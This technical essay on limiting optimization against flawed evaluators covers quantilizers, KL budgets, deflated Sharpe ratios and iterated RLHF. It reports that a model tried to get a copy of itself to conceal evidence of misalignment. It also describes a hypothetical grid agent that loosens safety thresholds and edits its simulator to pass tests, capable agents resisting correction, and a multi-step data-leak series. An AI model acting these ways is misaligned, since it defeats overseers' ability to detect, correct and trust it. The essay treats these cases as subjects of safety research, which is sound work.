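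In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt faults, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying ones, such as systematic power-seeking.

### Unreported trials in finance

Investors have long had to deal with hidden search. Analysts test trading strategies on past prices, in simulations called backtests, and often report only the best result. They usually report its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

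*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how easily luck produces a good backtest. If an analyst tests ten strategies that have no skill on one year of data, the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average. With five years of data, 45 independent strategies are enough for the best to reach 1 on average. In one demonstration, a search of 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of randomly generated prices found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27.

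They compare unreported trials to a fraud in which an investment manager tells half of, say, 1,024 people that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the procedure with the rest. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and does not know about the other 1,023 recipients.

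Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

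DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4)),

where SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The skewness s measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis k how common extreme returns are. The result is the approximate probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only SR₀ would have done worse than the one observed. A common requirement is at least 0.95.

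*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) applied the correction to a language model that searched for stock-trading strategies. The model could test strategies only through one program, which recorded every trial. Its best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. With 102 recorded trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, too low to pass. Over the next four years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks.

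The table shows how the verdict on this strategy depends on the number of trials, using the formula with the same spread of results.

| Trials counted | Annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck (SR₀) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.84 | 0.37 |

An analyst who reported only ten trials would have passed. Even an honest analyst may struggle to count the trials. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) reports eight rows of results from a plan that allows 14,580 combinations of settings and random seeds. Counting only those eight would understate the number of trials by a factor of about 1,800, but SR₀ by a factor of only about 2.7.

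Counting similar trials separately can overstate the number of independent trials. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups 2,304 trials into nine clusters and treats each cluster as one independent trial. This gave an SR₀ of 0.11, slightly above the observed Sharpe ratio of 0.09. Treating all 2,304 trials as independent would have raised SR₀ to about 0.25, if the spread of results were the same.

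An accurate count of trials doesn't protect against a contaminated generator. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Counting trials corrects for the selection ratio, but this strategy had its advantage before any selection began, because it used information it should not have had.

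Language models can bring in such information from their training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) calls this parametric knowledge leakage. If a model trained on text up to 2024 trades on 2020 prices in a simulation, its training data may already include what happened next. According to research cited in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), the language model GPT-4o could recall closing values of the S&P 500 stock index with an error below 1 percent for dates within its training period, but its errors grew sharply for later dates. The paper also cites evidence that most published trading agents based on language models fail to beat simple baselines after their training data end.

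### Comparing outputs with an earlier model

A developer can keep a reference model from before any training on the evaluator and compute how likely each output is under both models. This gives the generator's ratio for that output. The developer can also enforce a limit, by accepting a proposal x with probability

min(1, m · P(x)/G(x)).

If a share *a* of proposals pass this filter, an accepted output is at most *m*/*a* times as likely as it is under the reference model. With *m* = 10 and half the proposals accepted, the limit is 20. Taking the best of 50 accepted proposals raises it to 1,000.

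Harmless changes in style also produce enormous ratios. If training makes each of 200 words in an answer 10 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more likely. A strict filter would therefore reject nearly everything, while a loose one would also admit harmful outputs. If the model reasons before it answers, the developer also has to apply the limit to the reasoning and answer together, because computing the probability of the answer alone would require summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it.

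The filter can't detect a problem that the reference model shares, such as having read the evaluator's test questions or searching for flaws in the evaluator. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a partial check for memorized outcomes. It estimates how likely a model is to have memorized each company's result in training, and models the leak into a forecast as that estimate multiplied by the model's tendency to use the memory. A model may remember an outcome without using it, so a developer needs to test whether forecasts depend on the memory. The check covers only memorized outcomes, and a model that conceals what it knows might pass.

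### Records of training pressure

Developers can also record what they trained the generator on, including every evaluator whose scores they used, the number of scored samples, and the versions they discarded. Gencay argues that every evaluation should have to pass through a single program, so that none goes unrecorded. Developers can then keep one evaluator out of training and use it for the final check.

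Such a record shows that there was optimization pressure but not how it affected the outputs. It also misses outside pressure, such as when a developer trains on text from another company's model that was optimized against a similar evaluator. A reserved evaluator can't reveal errors it shares with the one used in training.

METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol on its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, since they may have learned to evade detection. It says that tests before release can't settle whether they have, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

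### Weaker generators

A smaller or older model, or one with no room for long reasoning, can do less hidden search, and its proposals are easier for people to understand. But a weak model may have learned from data that contain the evaluator's errors, and a long outer search can supply the optimization it lacks. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of a weaker model's passing programs is wrong, which can make selection more dangerous.

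### Why a trained generator may still be safer

Millidge argues that amortized optimizers are probably much safer than direct ones. A planner with enough computing power can act entirely unlike it has before, whereas a trained network tends to stay near its past behavior because it can't generalize accurately far beyond its training data. If the data contain almost no unsafe solutions, more computing power should make the network safer, because it will copy the data more faithfully.

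Training is also less likely than a very wide search to encounter a rare evaluator error. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one candidate in a billion. Training on a million scored candidates has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a candidate, while a search over ten billion will almost certainly find one. Errors that vary randomly from question to question also tend to cancel out in training, but best-of-N can exploit each one separately.

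The argument is weaker for errors that follow a pattern. If the evaluator overrates long answers, training can teach the generator to write long answers even on questions the evaluator never scored. The generator's safety then depends on who or what chose the solutions in its training data. Gao and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning and best-of-N at equal proxy scores also gives little sign that training is much safer.

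Millidge expects advanced AI systems to be mainly amortized, with some direct search, though he is highly uncertain. In such a system, the planner concentrates its search on candidates that the trained policy already favors. If the same evaluator guided the training, the search is most likely to find the evaluator's errors that the policy has already learned to exploit.

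## Repeated decisions and accumulated selection

Best-of-N and quantilizers guarantee that, in a single choice, no candidate becomes more than N or 1/q times as likely, respectively, as it was under the base distribution. But a warehouse robot picks a route on every trip, and a company may retrain its route generator every month. What the limit on each choice implies over a thousand choices depends on whether the harms add up or arise only from a particular combination of choices.

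### When harms add up

Suppose that total harm is the sum of the harm at each step. Suppose also that at every step, whatever has happened so far, a draw from the base would do harm of at most k on average. A q-quantilizer then does at most k/q at each step, so over T steps

expected total harm ≤ T · k/q.

A random route costs 5 dollars a trip on average, so random routes for 1,000 trips cost an average of 5,000 dollars. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses the routes for those trips loses at most 50,000 dollars on average. This limit is 10 times the average cost of random routes no matter how many trips the robot makes.

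This bound fails if the base is safe only in the situations it usually reaches. Suppose human drivers take a robot onto a loading ramp one day in a thousand, and one in ten of their routes from there goes over the edge and costs 50,000 dollars. The average loss is 5 dollars a day. A 0.1-quantilizer might go onto the ramp ten times as often and then choose the route over the edge every time, which costs 500 dollars a day on average. That is a hundred times the base's loss, because the tenfold increases from the two choices multiply.

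### When harm takes a series of steps

Some harm happens only if a system takes several particular steps in order. To leak a customer database, an office assistant might have to request access, export the records, compress the file and send it to an outside address, and each of these steps is routine on its own. A quantilizer can make each step up to 1/q times as likely, so it can make a whole series of T steps up to

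q^(−T)

times as likely. For ten steps at q = 0.1, that is 10 billion. If the base takes each harmful step one time in ten, it completes the series once in 10 billion attempts. If those steps also rank highest, the 0.1-quantilizer completes it every time.

Over repeated decisions, milder selection reaches the same result but takes longer. Picking the better of two draws at each of 30 steps can make a series of draws a billion times more likely than it would be without selection.

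The worst case requires the score to favor the harmful action at every step. This is unlikely to happen by chance if the evaluator scores each action only on its immediate effect. But a planner that scores each action by what it makes possible later will favor all ten steps if it overrates the outcome they lead to.

### Quantilizing whole plans

A system can avoid this multiplication by treating the whole series as one decision, drawing complete plans from the base distribution and quantilizing them by total score. No series is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the guarantee covers harm from actions that work together as well as harm that accumulates across separate actions.

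This protection greatly reduces the gain. Suppose a system has 100 separate tasks, and the scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The total score has a standard deviation of only 10, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out.

| Method (q = 0.1) | Average score per task | Largest ratio for all 100 choices together |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilize each choice | 1.75 | 10^100 |
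| Quantilize in ten blocks of ten tasks | 0.55 | 10^10 |
| Quantilize the whole plan | 0.18 | 10 |

To match the score of the first method, a whole-plan quantilizer would need a q of about 10^(−68). This helps explain why MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor's 2016 paper therefore also considers a series of independent games in which both the scores and the hidden costs add up. Under that assumption, quantilizing each choice is safe enough, and the gain grows with the number of games rather than with the square root of that number.

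The choice between the methods depends on whether a developer can rule out harm that spans several decisions. Ruling it out is easier for a robot that starts every trip from the same dock than for an assistant that keeps its files and passwords between days. Limiting whole plans also blocks useful work that people rarely do, since a long series of good decisions may be as improbable under the base as a long series of harmful ones.

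### Quantilal policies

A developer can also limit how often a system visits each situation. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) completed a method for doing this in Markov decision processes, which describe a task as a set of situations, or states, and the known probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Kosoy had defined quantilal policies and proved their main properties in an earlier essay.

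Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty of zero or more, which the reward leaves out. A policy's overall penalty is its average penalty over time, with later steps counting less. The only other assumption is that this average is at most 1 under a trusted reference policy. A constant η converts penalties into the units of the reward.

Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, again with later steps counting less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. In the worst case, the entire penalty falls on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The result that a policy can guarantee is therefore

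average reward − η · (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

A quantilal policy is one that maximizes this quantity. If η is the average amount by which the reward overrates states under the reference policy, the quantity is a lower bound on the true average reward.

For example, suppose a robot can divide its time among three states in any proportion, and η is 0.01. The reference policy spends 80 percent of its time in a state with a reward of 0, 19 percent in one with a reward of 1, and 1 percent in one with a reward of 1.2, which may come from a sensor fault.

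| Policy | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Always in the state with reward 1.2 | 1.20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Quantilal policy | 1.01 | 5 | 0.96 |

The quantilal policy spends 95 percent of its time in the second state and 5 percent in the third. In this example, it is the same as an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.2. In most tasks, a system has to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't freely choose how much time it spends in each, and no simple rule about a top fraction describes the best policy.

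Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. The guaranteed result approaches a limit as rewards in the distant future count for more.

The computation in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed result and, for each state and action, the share of time that the policy spends taking that action in that state. The program maximizes the guaranteed result under these constraints:

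- The shares are not negative and add up to one.
- The shares are consistent with the starting point and with where each action leads.
- The policy spends no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
- For every other state, the guaranteed result is at most the average reward minus η times that state's ratio.

The policy is each action's share divided by the total share of its state. Computing time grows polynomially with the size of the task, as it does for ordinary optimization.

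This method can cover coordinated harm only if the states record the steps that matter. If the final state of the leak is "database sent outside the company", the policy limits how much more often the system gets there, however many steps it takes. But tracking ten yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 1,024. Kosoy's algorithm also assumes that the developer knows where every action leads. For a robot, that knowledge would come from a world model, which has its own errors.

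### How budgets add

By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole series of decisions from the base is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories the system produces. Ten rounds of best-of-10 use 1.40 nats each, or 14.0 nats in total. A total budget of 5 nats covers 25 choices of the better of two draws. The same budget spread over 1,000 decisions allows 0.005 nats each, which can move the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most 0.1 standard deviations per decision.

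Under differential privacy, if replacing one record changes the probability of each of k answers by at most a factor of e^ε, it changes the probability of the whole set by at most a factor of e^(kε), so the privacy losses add up linearly. A tighter rule, advanced composition, allows a small probability δ that the limit fails. The total loss is then at most

ε√(2k · log(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, linear addition gives a total privacy loss of 100, while advanced composition gives 6.3 with a δ of one in a million. The second total is smaller because some answers make a given record look more likely to be in the data and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel. This cancellation is why adding noise makes it possible to answer about n² adaptive questions from n records, rather than about n.

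The same formula covers repeated selection if every density ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, as it does in soft selection when β times the range of the scores is at most ε. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions with ε = 0.01. Multiplying the worst-case ratios gives a bound of about 22,000 on how many times likelier a harmful series of decisions can become. Advanced composition gives a tighter bound of 5.8p plus one in a million on the probability of a series with base probability p. Selection this weak gains very little, raising the average score by at most about 0.25 percent of the range per decision.

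This reduction does not apply to quantilizers. They choose only candidates with a ratio of 1/q (apart from the one at the cutoff), so no small ratios offset the large ones.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Selection also accumulates when a developer trains a model on the winners of an earlier search. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the developers of the language model Llama 2 trained it further on best-of-N outputs.

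Suppose a developer takes the best of ten outputs for many prompts, trains a new model that imitates the winners exactly, and repeats the process with the new model. Let u again be the share of the original model's outputs that score lower than a given output. As an earlier section showed, the best of ten draws from the original model scores below that output with probability u^10. The second model's outputs have this distribution, so the best of ten of them scores below it with probability (u^10)^10, or u^100. After a third round the probability is u^1,000, the same as for the best of 1,000 draws from the original model.

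No single round looks strong, because each makes an output at most ten times as likely as it was under the previous model. In the warehouse, the share of routes through the pallet would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, then 9.5 percent, then 63 percent.

| Rule in each round | Equivalent after three rounds | Sum of the KL divergences of the rounds (nats) | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
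|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | 4.21 | 5.91 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.001-quantilizer | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Tilting with β = 1, bell-curve scores | Tilting with β = 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| First to pass a fixed check, 10 percent pass rate | One round | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The chain rule doesn't apply here because every round reweights the same choice, so adding up the divergences from each round can underestimate the total. The error is large for tilting, where the strengths β add across rounds and the divergence grows with the square of their sum. With a fixed check, however, once a model imitates only the outputs that pass, all its outputs pass and further rounds change nothing. Retraining therefore compounds selection only if the standard rises as the model improves.

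Real training imitates imperfectly. It tends to miss very rare flaws and pick up systematic errors (see the previous section), so retraining mainly compounds the systematic errors.

Developers also often improve the evaluator between rounds. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they collect people's comparisons of the new model's answers, update the reward model and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process with a gold-standard reward model as the ground truth. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared.

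The most robust choice in those simulations was to start each round of training from the original model, although this left less room for optimization. The density-ratio argument suggests that this helps because the selection applied to earlier models no longer accumulates in the policy, while the improved reward model carries over. New comparisons also helped Bakshi and Bose's robot open its drawer in 2026. Both results depend on labels that reveal the evaluator's errors, so more rounds will not remove an error shared by the people who compare answers.

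### Copies and teams that share an evaluator

Many copies of one system can accumulate selection at the same time. Suppose 1,000 warehouses each run a robot for one trip, and a robot on a random route has a 0.1 percent chance of crashing. The chance of ten or more crashes is about 1 in 9 million. If every robot instead takes the route that scores best out of ten in its simulator, and all the simulators omit the same pallet, each robot has a 1 percent chance of crashing, and the chance of ten or more crashes is about 54 percent.

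The expected number of crashes rises only tenfold, as the one-step bound guarantees. That number is all that matters if ten crashes are ten times as bad as one, but if a repair service can cope with two crashes a day and not ten, the harm also depends on how many happen on the same day. Many crashes can fall on the same day without the robots communicating or planning anything.

Selection can also accumulate across teams of developers. If each of 50 teams keeps the best of 20 versions of a system, and the company releases the version with the highest score, it has chosen the best of 1,000, even though no team tested more than 20. The information in an evaluator's answers can accumulate in the same way. The earlier bound allowed 23 pass-or-fail answers from a test of 4,000 questions. If five teams each use 23 and learn from one another's results, they have used 115 answers from the same test.

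The evaluator therefore has to keep the count, with every team's queries on one record. A single company can do this by running all evaluations through one program. It is much harder for a public test that many companies use, because a company that starts from a competitor's published winner inherits the selection that produced it without knowing how many versions the competitor discarded.

### A running budget against the original base

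A developer can set one budget for everything a system does between two reviews, measured against the original base. If the budget is a total density ratio of 1,000, the system may take the best of ten draws three times and must then use single draws from the base. Or it may spread the budget over 1,000 decisions, with a ratio of about 1.007 each. Either way, no series of choices becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base, so the guarantee also covers harm from coordinated choices.

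The developer might save the budget for the decisions where a better choice is worth most. A review can restore the budget only if it would interrupt a harmful series, for example by finding and deleting files that the system set aside for later. When retraining, the developer compares each new model with the original as well as with the previous one. After three rounds of best-of-10, the ratio is 10 relative to the previous model but 1,000 relative to the original.

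The original base becomes less useful as the world changes. If a company rearranges its warehouse, the old drivers' routes run into the new shelves. A model trained to imitate those drivers can still propose routes, but it has to guess what they would have done. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this makes a KL limit unreliable. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people it learned from would never take, so it gives them a meaningful probability, which a system that optimizes for reward can then increase. If the imitator gives such an action a 1 percent chance, making it certain uses only 4.6 nats of the KL limit.

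They add that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple to describe, and that a cautious imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior. The imitator may also treat the system's first strange action as evidence of how the people it imitates behave. Further strange actions would then be more probable under the base and use up little of the budget.

Collecting new data can keep the base up to date, but some of that data may come from the system itself. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on taking the base from a model of human behavior, suggested deliberately feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of, say, fairly good biology research gradually improves. The reader didn't know whether this would be safer. The essay's writer replied that a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating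 people to imitating a deceptive AI, but took little comfort from this because a continuous path could plausibly still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

A simple calculation shows how much of the system's own output a base can absorb. Suppose that in each update a share s of the records are winners of best-of-N from the previous base, and the rest come from people whose behavior hasn't changed. If no output was more than r times as likely under the previous base as under the human data, the limit for the new base is

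(1 − s) + s · N · r.

With N = 10 and half the records coming from the system, the limit rises from 1 to 5.5, 28 and then about 140 over three updates. With 5 percent from the system, it never exceeds 1.9. The limit stays bounded only if s, the system's share of the records, is below 1/N, which is one in ten here. To apply this rule, a developer has to know which records came from people and which of those people copied the system's suggestions.

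## What limits on optimization cost

A running budget stops selection from building up, but it limits good plans as well as harmful ones. The size of the loss depends on how rare the best plans are, and researchers disagree about whether to accept it.

### Rare disasters and rare discoveries

The density-ratio bound limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose that one plan in a billion from the base distribution would cure a certain disease and one in a billion would cause a disaster. A 0.001-quantilizer makes no plan more than a thousand times as likely, so in each decision it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the disaster, and the same limit applies to the cure.

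A developer could run the quantilizer repeatedly until it finds the cure. But if the evaluator ranks both the cure and the disaster at the top, each has a one-in-a-million chance in every run, so the disaster is as likely to come first. Tightening the limit delays both without changing those odds. To improve the odds, people have to check each plan before the system carries it out, or build an evaluator that can tell the two apart. A million runs may be practical if a computer can check each result, as it can with a formal proof, but not if chemists have to make and test a drug each time.

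A KL limit blocks much less. With the 5-nat limit from the earlier example, a system can choose the cure about 27 percent of the time, as often as it can choose the catastrophe.

Developers can also make the cure more common in the base distribution. If one in 100,000 plans written by specialists contains the cure, the 0.001-quantilizer can find it 1 percent of the time. This helps only if the disaster isn't also more common in the specialists' plans.

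### When restraint costs little

Many tasks don't need an extraordinary plan. If true values follow a bell curve and the evaluator ranks plans perfectly, the top 1 percent of plans average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.86. A 0.01-quantilizer, which picks at random from that top 1 percent, therefore gets 55 percent of the gain from a best-of-a-million search, and it multiplies the chance of choosing any given plan by at most 100 instead of a million. If one plan in 10 million does some harm that the evaluator misses, the quantilizer chooses such a plan in at most one of 100,000 decisions, compared with up to almost 10 percent of decisions for the search.

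Limiting optimization preserves a much smaller share of the gain when exceptional plans are far better than good ones. The table uses the same three distributions as the earlier table of errors, but here they describe true values, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution of true values | Average of the top 1 percent | Average of the best of a million | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
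| Normal | 2.67 | 4.86 | 55% |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 13.4 | 34% |
| Power law | 6.31 | 155 | 4% |

Routine office work may resemble the first row, and the search for new drugs or inventions may resemble the last. Kwa and colleagues' results suggest that strong selection works best when values have much heavier tails than errors, so a limit can sacrifice the most value where it is least needed. A developer who can't measure either tail can't tell whether a task is one of these cases. A limit loses no value when it only prevents search past the point where more search lowers the true value, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

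### Goldilocks' law

Developers want systems that can do more than imitate people. Marklund and colleagues use the term "consequentialist" for objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. With such an objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Their main theorem, which an earlier section introduced, shows how much information a fixed objective of this kind must contain to keep a very capable agent safe:

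bits ≥ (1/a) · KL(v‖b).

Here *a* is the agent's chance of being able to bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The safety threshold is *v*, and *b* is roughly the value an agent would produce by optimizing a reward unrelated to what people want. The KL term is the divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *b*. The earlier example, which required 2.3 million bits, has a *v* of 0.5, a *b* of 0.01 and an *a* of one in a million. If *a* were one in a hundred, the bound would be only 233 bits.

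The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a blackout in one city is terrible learns nothing about a blackout in the next city. Real preferences have far more structure, and a reward model can learn some of it. The version of the theorem for groups of similar outcomes still allows no generalization from one group to another.

They illustrate the danger with the coding agent for an energy grid. Suppose its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer can correct the reward for any known failure, but there are too many possible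 failures to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues then ask what a developer can achieve with a small number of bits. They consider an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL divergence from a baseline.

The baseline is a random choice among the best "uninformed" policies, those an agent would pick if it knew nothing about its environment or about what people want. The result is an exponential tilt of the baseline, with λ in the role of β. A theorem called Goldilocks' law states that, however small the limit in bits, some proxy reward within that limit and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than the baseline. The only condition is that some of the baseline policies sometimes do better than others.

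When λ is zero, the agent does as well as the baseline. A small increase shifts probability toward policies with a higher proxy reward, which raises the true reward if the two rewards tend to rise together among the baseline policies. A very large λ effectively removes the limit on the agent, which ends in catastrophe if the proxy contains too few bits.

Goldilocks' law doesn't give the right λ or the size of the gain. It guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one a developer has. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, any amount of search against the learned reward made the robot do worse. The baseline is also easy to beat in some settings, since an uninformed robot just falls over.

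Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent also limits the value it can produce. To reduce the risk without that loss, they suggest updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### Is the loss worth accepting?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that optimization needs a limit because nobody can know in advance where it turns harmful. They identify two gaps between what developers intend and what a trained system does. Training never finds the exact optimum of its objective, because networks and data are finite and training stops early. The objective is also only a proxy, since nobody can write down everything people want as a formula. Whether these gaps become harmful under strong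 optimization depends on how their tails compare with the tail of the true goal, which nobody can measure without a formula for that goal.

They also expect capable agents to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A developer who passes the turning point might then be unable to go back, so they call for a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. A developer could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the network's capacity so that it can't be optimized further.

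The weak step is their claim that harmful optimization is a plausible default. They note that the results on tails hold only for particular families of distributions, and ignorance of the tails doesn't show that they are heavy. That ignorance also makes the limit hard to set, because a developer who doesn't know where further optimization becomes harmful can't tell whether a margin is generous or far too small. The case for accepting the loss from stopping early depends mainly on irreversibility, since a developer can resume training later but may not get another chance after stopping too late.

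By contrast, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, expect satisficers and quantilizers to reduce performance significantly, because these methods restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. They don't expect the protection to justify the lost performance. This judgment isn't based on measurements, and it is easier to accept for tasks like those in the last row of the table than for those in the first.

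Shah and colleagues see more promise in limiting particular kinds of optimization, for example by making an agent act as though it were less certain about the world. Under a rule called minimax regret, the agent considers several possible worlds and works out how far each plan would fall short of the best plan in each one. It then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose a warehouse robot could save 2 dollars by taking a short route but would lose 5,000 dollars if a pallet blocked it. The long route can fall short by at most 2 dollars and the short one by about 5,000, so the robot takes the long route. The rule works only if the worlds considered include one with the pallet. Shah and colleagues expect its purest forms to reduce performance a lot too, but think researchers may be able to shrink the loss.

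Another option is MONA, the one-step training with an overseer's approval described earlier. According to Shah and colleagues, nobody had tested most of these methods in frontier systems, with MONA the notable exception. They also suggest giving an AI system well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. They argue that this sacrifices little, because curing diseases or addressing climate change takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

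The MONA paper recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance under conditions close to real use. Performance is much easier to measure than safety, because MONA helps most when the overseer would not have noticed the problem, and evidence that it helped is hardest to collect in those cases.

### Competition between developers

A developer who limits optimization when competitors don't may lose customers to them. According to *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), there will be constant pressure to put performance before safety, and safe systems are unlikely to perform as quickly as unsafe ones. If customers move to an unlimited system, the limit costs the careful developer money and does little to reduce overall risk.

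This pressure is weak when customers can see the failures, because a system that has passed its peak gives worse answers and loses customers to competitors too. It is strong when failures are rare. Suppose a limit makes every answer slightly worse but cuts the chance of a serious failure from one in 10,000 to one in a million. A customer who asks 100 questions notices the worse answers, but would have had only about a 1 percent chance of a serious failure without the limit.

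Shah and colleagues reply that developers need broad agreement on standards, to prevent competitive pressure from causing a race to the bottom on safety. A standard that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being careful. The standard also has to cover optimization during training. If inspectors count only the candidates a system tests when in use, developers can do the optimization in training instead.

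### What developers of reasoning models do

In 2025, some developers dropped the usual KL penalty when they trained models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. The system also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because reward models often suffer from reward hacking.

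*Magistral* (2025) also removed the penalty when training its reasoning model. It reports that the model diverged substantially with or without the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the original model wasn't worth the computing it required. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left the penalty out because its two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both models.

Other developers kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied its strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 and measures the penalty from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In *KARL* (2026), the reference can be the base model or an earlier checkpoint from the same training.

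*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty on divergence from a reference model, partly to stop the model from overfitting to false reward signals. As training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated and learning slowed, so the researchers replaced the reference from time to time with a more recent copy of the model. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves from the original.

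These penalties only weakly limit optimization. The coefficient is the reciprocal of β, so a smaller coefficient allows stronger optimization. Suppose a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. With a coefficient of 0.04, ideal training would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. With 0.001, the factor would be e¹⁰⁰⁰. If a faulty test gives the point to a wrong answer, that answer's odds are multiplied by the same factor.

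Real training falls far short of this ideal, and even a weak penalty can then limit it. Suppose a model writes 2,000 words of reasoning and its choice of each word has diverged from the original model's by 0.01 nats. The total divergence is 20 nats. At a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is 0.8 points, nearly as much as the reward for a correct answer. At 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 points. This may explain why the penalty and long reasoning conflict, since most of the divergence can come from changes in style.

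The measured effects of the penalty vary. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the breakdown of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than weaker penalties did. The researchers think the strong penalty kept the model too close to its starting point and restricted exploration. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters performed about equally well with and without a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this.

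Most of these developers therefore treat the penalty as a way to stabilize training, and keep or drop it based on how it affects accuracy and computing. They all publish their methods, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies with secret methods do.

Several of these projects also discourage large changes in a single update. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, the model gains nothing by making a word more than 1.4 times as likely in one round of updates. But twenty such increases would make the word more than 800 times as likely, so this limits the speed of training but not its total effect.

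When answers can be checked, the evaluator makes fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to accept a weaker limit. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a developer who drops the penalty has to rely on the quality of the tests instead.
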